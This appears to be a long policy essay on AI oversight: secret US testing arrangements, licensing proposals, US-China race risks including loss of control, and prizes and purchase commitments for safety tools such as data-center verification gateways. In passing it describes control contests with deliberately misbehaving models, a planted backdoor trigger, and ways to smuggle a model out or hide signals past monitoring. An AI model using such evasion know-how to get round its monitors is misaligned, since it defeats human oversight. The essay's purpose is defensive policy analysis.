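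Safety rules could also affect the supply of open-weight models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed its testing rules privately to some companies but not to most open-source developers. Those developers can't plan for requirements they haven't seen, which also creates uncertainty for public bodies that rely on their models.

### Who can refuse an AI model

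A drug company needs the FDA's permission to test a drug on people and again to sell it. No US federal agency has a general power to stop a company from releasing an AI model. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had compared their plans for AI oversight to an "FDA for AI". President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, however, does not authorize any mandatory license or advance approval.

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary arrangement instead. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to hack computer systems.

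The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate federal body, tests models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). This testing is also voluntary. The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to submit new models before release.

Outsiders can't judge how well the White House's framework works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still secret in September, a month after officials had finalized it. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The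 Many Open Questions*. Even a voluntary program could be one if companies feel unable to say no, but it is hard to tell without the documents.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). These laws are closer to the FDA's monitoring of drugs already on sale than to its approval of new ones.

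The closest thing to drug approval for AI is the FDA's review of AI medical devices, which it checks before sale and can recall. Most of these devices do one narrow job that reviewers can assess, but the agency has more trouble with general language models. Woebot Health closed its therapy chatbot app in 2025, and its founder blamed the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements and the agency's uncertainty about how to regulate language models. This is weak evidence that regulation holds back medical AI in general, because it is only one company's closure and *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), which describes the case, also cites a study that found no drop in approvals of AI devices under the EU's AI Act.

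Several proposals would give regulators of general AI the power to refuse approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses licensing modeled on the regulation of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants, in which developers would have to make a case for a model's safety before they begin building it. Belfield would eventually require regulators' approval for both the largest training runs and the release of the finished models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the government define levels of danger and place independent examiners inside AI companies.

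Requiring permission before training makes more sense for AI than requiring it only before sale, because someone could steal a dangerous model or misuse it inside the company before it goes on sale. But a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Governments have used the amount of computing as a rough substitute for testing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains why this measure now works less well. Early rules counted the computing used for pretraining, but developers now gain more from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and from letting the model use more computing when it answers.

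Requiring approval for AI models would not by itself reproduce the drug system. The AI Now Institute points out that doctors, insurers and whistleblowers strengthen the FDA's oversight. A doctor who distrusts an approved drug can prescribe another. People affected by an AI system often don't choose it, and may not know that an employer or a bank has used it on them.

A government's own model would raise a further problem, because officials would be judging other officials' work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) already objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers depend on the government for money, not on AI companies, so they could be well placed to judge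 a company's model but are less suited to judging a government's.

Foreign testers would be more independent. Britain's AI Security Institute could assess an American public model, and American testers could assess a British one, much as several countries' regulators reached their own decisions on the chikungunya vaccine. Conner asks whether the White House's framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If so, it would rule out one of the best checks on a public project.

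### When finishing sooner adds to the danger

During the pandemic, getting a vaccine sooner was almost always better. D'Souza and colleagues argue that in such an emergency a government should worry more about failing than about spending too much, because a few wasted billions are small compared with trillions in losses. Speeding up frontier AI, however, could itself cause losses on that scale.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people. The first is that the United States might lose. The second is war. AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge the other's strength, and a country that feared permanent inferiority might attack while it still could. The third is that people could lose control of AI, because developers in a hurry would cut back on safety work and might not notice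 that a system was pursuing the wrong goals.

The probability of the third danger is very uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power poses a large threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none. But even a small probability could outweigh the gains from speed. Finishing sooner is worthwhile only if

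B > Δp × L

where B is the benefit of having the AI earlier, Δp is the increase in the chance of disaster, and L is the loss if disaster happens. Suppose finishing a year earlier is worth $1 trillion and losing control would cost $1,000 trillion, or roughly nine years of the world's economic output. An increase of just a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of disaster would then cancel the whole benefit. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why the argument for speed in a pandemic does not automatically apply to AI.

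Supporters of a fast program argue that others will build powerful AI anyway, so holding back would only give them the lead. That argument is strongest if a rival is already racing. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a huge American program could prompt China to start.

A public project could also slow a race. Belfield's allied project would start with a pilot, later absorb the remaining projects, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Companies that now compete to release models first would have less reason to cut corners. Governments could enforce the arrangement through the chip supply, because many steps in making chips can each be done by only one to three companies in the world. Belfield compares this with sensitive nuclear goods, which each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

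The project would have this effect only if it replaced its rivals. If the companies kept their own programs, a joint project would just be another competitor, and COVAX shows the risk of pooling efforts when the strongest members can act alone. An alliance that excluded China might also reduce competition between companies while making China more afraid of falling behind. Belfield acknowledges that the control over chips would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models with much less computing power.

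Verification tools carry less of this risk. A reliable way to check data centers would make it easier for the United States and China to trust an agreement to slow down, and it would not make either country's AI more powerful. There is a good case for paying extra to have these tools sooner, as there is for vaccines.

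## Prizes and advance purchase commitments for AI safety tools

Most AI safety funders pay for attempts, as Britain's Alignment Project does with its grants. In *AI safety prizes* (2026), Oscar Delaney proposes that they also pay for results. Delaney thinks prizes work best when anyone can check a solution and nobody can predict the winner, since a funder should hire an obvious winner directly.

DARPA's races for driverless cars met both conditions. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for crossing a desert course, and no car finished. It doubled the prize for 2005, and five vehicles completed the course. The judges mainly had to check which vehicles finished and how long they took.

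Supporters of prizes also argue that grants can't absorb the money that may soon reach the field. Employees of AI companies could donate billions of dollars, while only a few dozen people assess AI safety grants. With a prize, these assessors don't have to judge every application in advance, but somebody still has to write the rules, find entrants and judge the results. In a comment on the forum version of *AI safety prizes*, a reader named Austin argues that finding entrants matters more than offering a large prize, and thinks a blog's book review contest found more talent than some essay contests with large prizes.

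Evaluators of the pneumococcal vaccine scheme found evidence of faster uptake, but not of faster research. Advocates sometimes overstate this precedent. For example, the forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* credits the scheme with speeding up both development and distribution by about five years.

### Britain's early orders for AI chips

Britain already uses pull funding for AI chips, but not for AI safety tools. In December 2026 it announced contracts worth £146.8 million with the companies Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (UK government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026)). *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* reports that officials modeled the scheme on the way Britain bought COVID-19 vaccines. The government calls the scheme an advance market commitment, but it is closer to an advance purchase agreement because the contracts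 are with named companies.

The chips have to outperform the best existing hardware, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. This requirement is easy to measure, but the standard rises whenever a competitor releases a better chip. The companies waited months longer than expected for the contracts, which officials had planned to award in the summer (UK government, *UK AI Hardware Plan*, 2026).

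A £100 million scheme that opened in August 2026 is more closely related to AI safety. One of its first four competitions is for tools that test the security of AI agents, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The scheme pays companies, sometimes upfront, to build and demonstrate their technology, so it is closer to push funding than to a prize.

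### Which safety results a funder can check

Delaney thinks hardware for verifying how operators use AI chips is the most promising target, because engineers can describe what they need in detail. Other kinds of safety research are harder to specify.

| Target | How well can a funder check success? | Possible way to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that verify chip use | Well, by measuring speed, accuracy and resistance to attack | Purchase commitment |
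| AI control, which limits the harm a disobedient model can do | Fairly well, on tests with planted attacks | Prize with secret tests |
| Interpretability, which studies how models work inside | Partly, for narrow puzzles | Small, frequent prizes |
| Alignment as a whole | Poorly | Grants, perhaps with awards for past work |

Some hardware goals already have a measured baseline. Inspectors might want to wipe a data center's memory regularly so that nobody could keep a secret training run going. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* puts the time needed to wipe one current Nvidia system at about 24 hours, or 43 minutes if permanent storage is excluded. A funder could offer a prize for wiping the whole system, including permanent storage, within an hour.

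Other hardware is too well understood to need a prize. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technologies are enough to build data centers that protect AI models from hostile governments. A government can buy such a data center through ordinary procurement.

For AI control, Delaney suggests a contest in which a weak model supervises a stronger one that researchers have trained to misbehave. The winner would have to catch a minimum share of the harmful actions within a fixed computing budget. The rules would also need to limit false alarms, since a supervisor could otherwise reach that minimum by flagging everything.

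The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered a $50,000 interpretability prize for finding a hidden trigger they had planted in an open-weight model. The organizers could check entries easily because they knew the answer. But finding a planted trigger doesn't prove that a method would find a flaw nobody knows about. Researchers also change methods quickly, so a prize for a particular technique could be irrelevant within a year.

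Alignment is the hardest target because nobody can specify what a full solution would look like. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable when a diverse panel of researchers agrees that someone has solved the problem, but doubts that this is the best approach because progress will probably come in many small steps. A mistaken award could also be dangerous if it persuaded governments to trust an unsafe system. Delaney hopes that advanced AI could help judge prizes, but the judges of an alignment prize would then rely on the kind of system whose trustworthiness was in question.

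A reader of Delaney's essay suggests letting juries define success. For each year of work, ten juries, convened one a year, would each award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in that year. Covering ten years of work would cost $1 billion. Later juries would know more about what had mattered, but researchers could only guess what those juries would value.

### A hypothetical order for 16,000 gateways

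Delaney suggests a commitment to buy devices that limit data centers to inference, meaning they could run finished models but not train new ones. The idea comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Enforcing such a limit would take several devices, possibly including a gateway that records everything entering or leaving a data center.

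*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how an inspector could check whether an AI data center is doing the work its operator declared. A gateway turns each group of messages into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the messages. The inspector gets only the hashes, and the operator keeps the messages. Later, the inspector picks some hashes and the operator sends the matching messages to a secure facility, where computers repeat the work to check that it matches what the operator declared.

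The gateway also removes ways for the operator to hide signals, such as in the timing of messages. Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The gateway can't stop secret work inside the building, but it makes it harder to get the results out.

Stock exchanges already use similar recording equipment. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that the parts for a site like xAI's Colossus 1 would cost $885,000. That covers about 150 processors and allows for 100 times the expected traffic. The site itself cost about $9.3 billion. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that verifying AI work in data centers could be possible within a few years with a serious effort.

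A buyer could begin with a short target product profile. The limits in this one are illustrative, as are the prices and quantities that follow.

| Requirement | Minimum standard | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Records all message contents on a 400-gigabit link | Send a known stream at full speed and look for gaps |
| Later checking | Operator can reproduce 99.99% of hashes after a year | Challenge hashes at random |
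| Confidentiality | Inspector receives only hashes and times | Operator checks a copy of every bit sent |
| Hidden signals | At most 100 bits a second through timing and message labels | Pay specialists to try to beat the limit |
| Delay | At most 20 milliseconds | Measure under heavy traffic |
| Reliability | Fails no more often than the surrounding network | Run for a year at two working sites |

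Suppose several governments want 16,000 gateways, enough for 100 sites, each with 150 devices and ten spares. A gateway costs $8,000 to make, plus $2,000 for its share of the production line. Data centers pay a capped price of $10,000, which just covers these two costs. A company also has to spend $60 million on development and security testing, with a 50% chance of success. It can recover that money only through a subsidy.

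The governments would need a $120 million fund to attract one company. But a flaw in a single supplier's design could compromise every site, so they want two companies to try. If only one company succeeds, it gets the whole fund, and if both succeed, they split it equally. If their chances are independent, each company has a 25% chance of getting the whole fund and a 25% chance of getting half. Each company's expected share is therefore 37.5%, so the fund has to hold $160 million for a company to break even.

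That comes to a subsidy of $10,000 per gateway. The second company raises the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%. Including the subsidy, the gateways for each site would cost $3.2 million, or about 0.03% of what Colossus 1 cost. Cankaya aims to keep the cost of monitoring below 5% of the value of the computing equipment, and ideally below 1%.

The governments also want 400 gateways a month, which would complete the order in 40 months. As in the pneumococcal contracts, a company's share of the fund depends on the capacity it promises. A company that promises 200 a month gets half the fund. If its rival fails, it can claim the other half by doubling its capacity.

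### How the order could fail

Locking the subsidy in an account would protect companies from hold-up. But the governments could still fail to agree on a treaty requiring the devices, and then few data centers would buy them.

Suppose the companies think there is a 50% chance of a treaty, and expect orders for only 4,000 gateways without one. Expected orders fall to 10,000, and the expected subsidy falls to $100 million, too little to attract even one company. The governments could raise the subsidy to $16,000 per gateway or promise to buy all 16,000 gateways with or without a treaty. The promise makes more sense because the governments have much more control than the companies over whether a treaty happens. But if there were no treaty, the governments would spend $240 million, including the subsidy, on 12,000 gateways they didn't want.

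Private customers might reduce this risk. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that developers, data center owners and customers want better ways to prove what AI systems are doing. But a customer checking that a provider runs the promised model may need a different device from an inspector looking for secret training.

The vaccine economists wanted poor countries to pay part of the price so that they would turn down a useless product. That safeguard could backfire here, because the data center owner who pays for the gateway is also being inspected. An owner with something to hide would prefer a gateway that misses it. The inspectors should therefore decide which gateways qualify.

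A specification can also become obsolete before the devices arrive. Cankaya expects more of the traffic between chips to move over copper wires inside racks, and optical splitters don't work on copper. Optical taps ordered for use inside data centers could then miss much of the traffic. Gateways at the edge of the site are less vulnerable, since messages to the outside still have to pass through them. But a site that switched from text to video could produce far more data than the buyer had planned for.

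The governments could order four batches of 4,000 and fix the specification for each one 18 months before delivery. They would have to pay for any batch that met its specification, even if their needs had changed. Otherwise, companies would fear that the governments could also use late revisions to force the price down.

Companies could also build a poor device that technically meets the specification. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* points out that "hashing all network traffic" could mean several things, from hashing whole packets to hashing only their contents. A company might choose the easiest version and include in the hash the labels that direct messages through the network. Operators don't usually keep those labels, so they couldn't reproduce the hashes later. The device would pass a speed test but be useless to inspectors, which is why the profile includes a check after a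 year. The buyer could also keep some tests secret and hold back part of the payment until the gateways had worked at real sites.

Even a gateway that met every requirement would leave gaps, so buying 16,000 of them without the other parts of a verification system would achieve little. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator could smuggle out a large model in under three days by hiding information in a model's answers. Better ways of repeating the model's work exactly could narrow that gap. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines traffic records with physical monitoring, memory wipes and repeated calculations on different hardware.

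### Capital, secrecy and paying later

A small team may have the best design but no way to finance $60 million of work. Britain's chip contracts show that well-funded companies are better placed to compete. By June 2026, Fractile and OLIX had already raised more than £320 million between them. The government is now both a customer and a part-owner of the two companies, so other bidders may wonder whether future contests will be fair.

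Prizes can also discourage researchers from sharing early results and failed ideas, so several teams may spend money solving the same intermediate problem. Some duplication is useful if the teams try different designs, but paying five teams to write the same testing software is wasteful. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners publish them.

Secrecy is an even bigger problem for verification devices, because rival governments will want to examine the design before they trust it. The contract could require the developer to publish the design, but then a competitor might copy it and take the orders. Reserving part of the order for the original developer would protect its reward.

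Delaney also argues that funders with very high investment returns should prefer to pay later, and that this could more than double the value of their money. A reader objects that entrants have investment opportunities too. If a funder can double its money in a year, a $2 million prize paid next year costs it $1 million today. But even if success is certain, an entrant who spends $1 million now and could also have doubled it needs the full $2 million to break even, so the funder saves nothing by paying later.

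The funder gains from waiting if it earns higher returns than the entrants. If the entrant could have earned only 10%, a prize of $1.1 million would be enough and would cost the funder $550,000 today. A small team that has to borrow at a high rate would need a larger prize. Entrants also have to believe the money will still be there. A fund invested in AI companies might grow quickly or collapse, while one in safe assets would be more credible but would give up most of the advantage of waiting.

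### Combining grants with a purchase commitment

Grants are better for the first version of the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A funder could pay six teams $1 million each, publish what they learn, and use it to write a better specification. Grants also let funders favor designs for reasons that are hard to test in a finished product. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, for example, prioritizes chip-checking research that uses local or decentralized methods to protect privacy.

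The governments could reimburse half of each company's $60 million once a demonstration works and let the company recover the rest through the purchase commitment. The subsidy fund would then need only $80 million instead of $160 million. The expected public cost would stay at $120 million, because the governments would pay $60 million upfront whether or not the gateways worked. Companies with less capital could afford to enter, while each would still have $30 million of its own at stake.

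Grants should remain the main source of money for alignment research and most interpretability work. Researchers in these fields often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, and they need to share partial results. Funders could add a modest annual award for the best work of earlier years. Austin suggests a "Nobel prize for ai safety" that would rely mainly on prestige.
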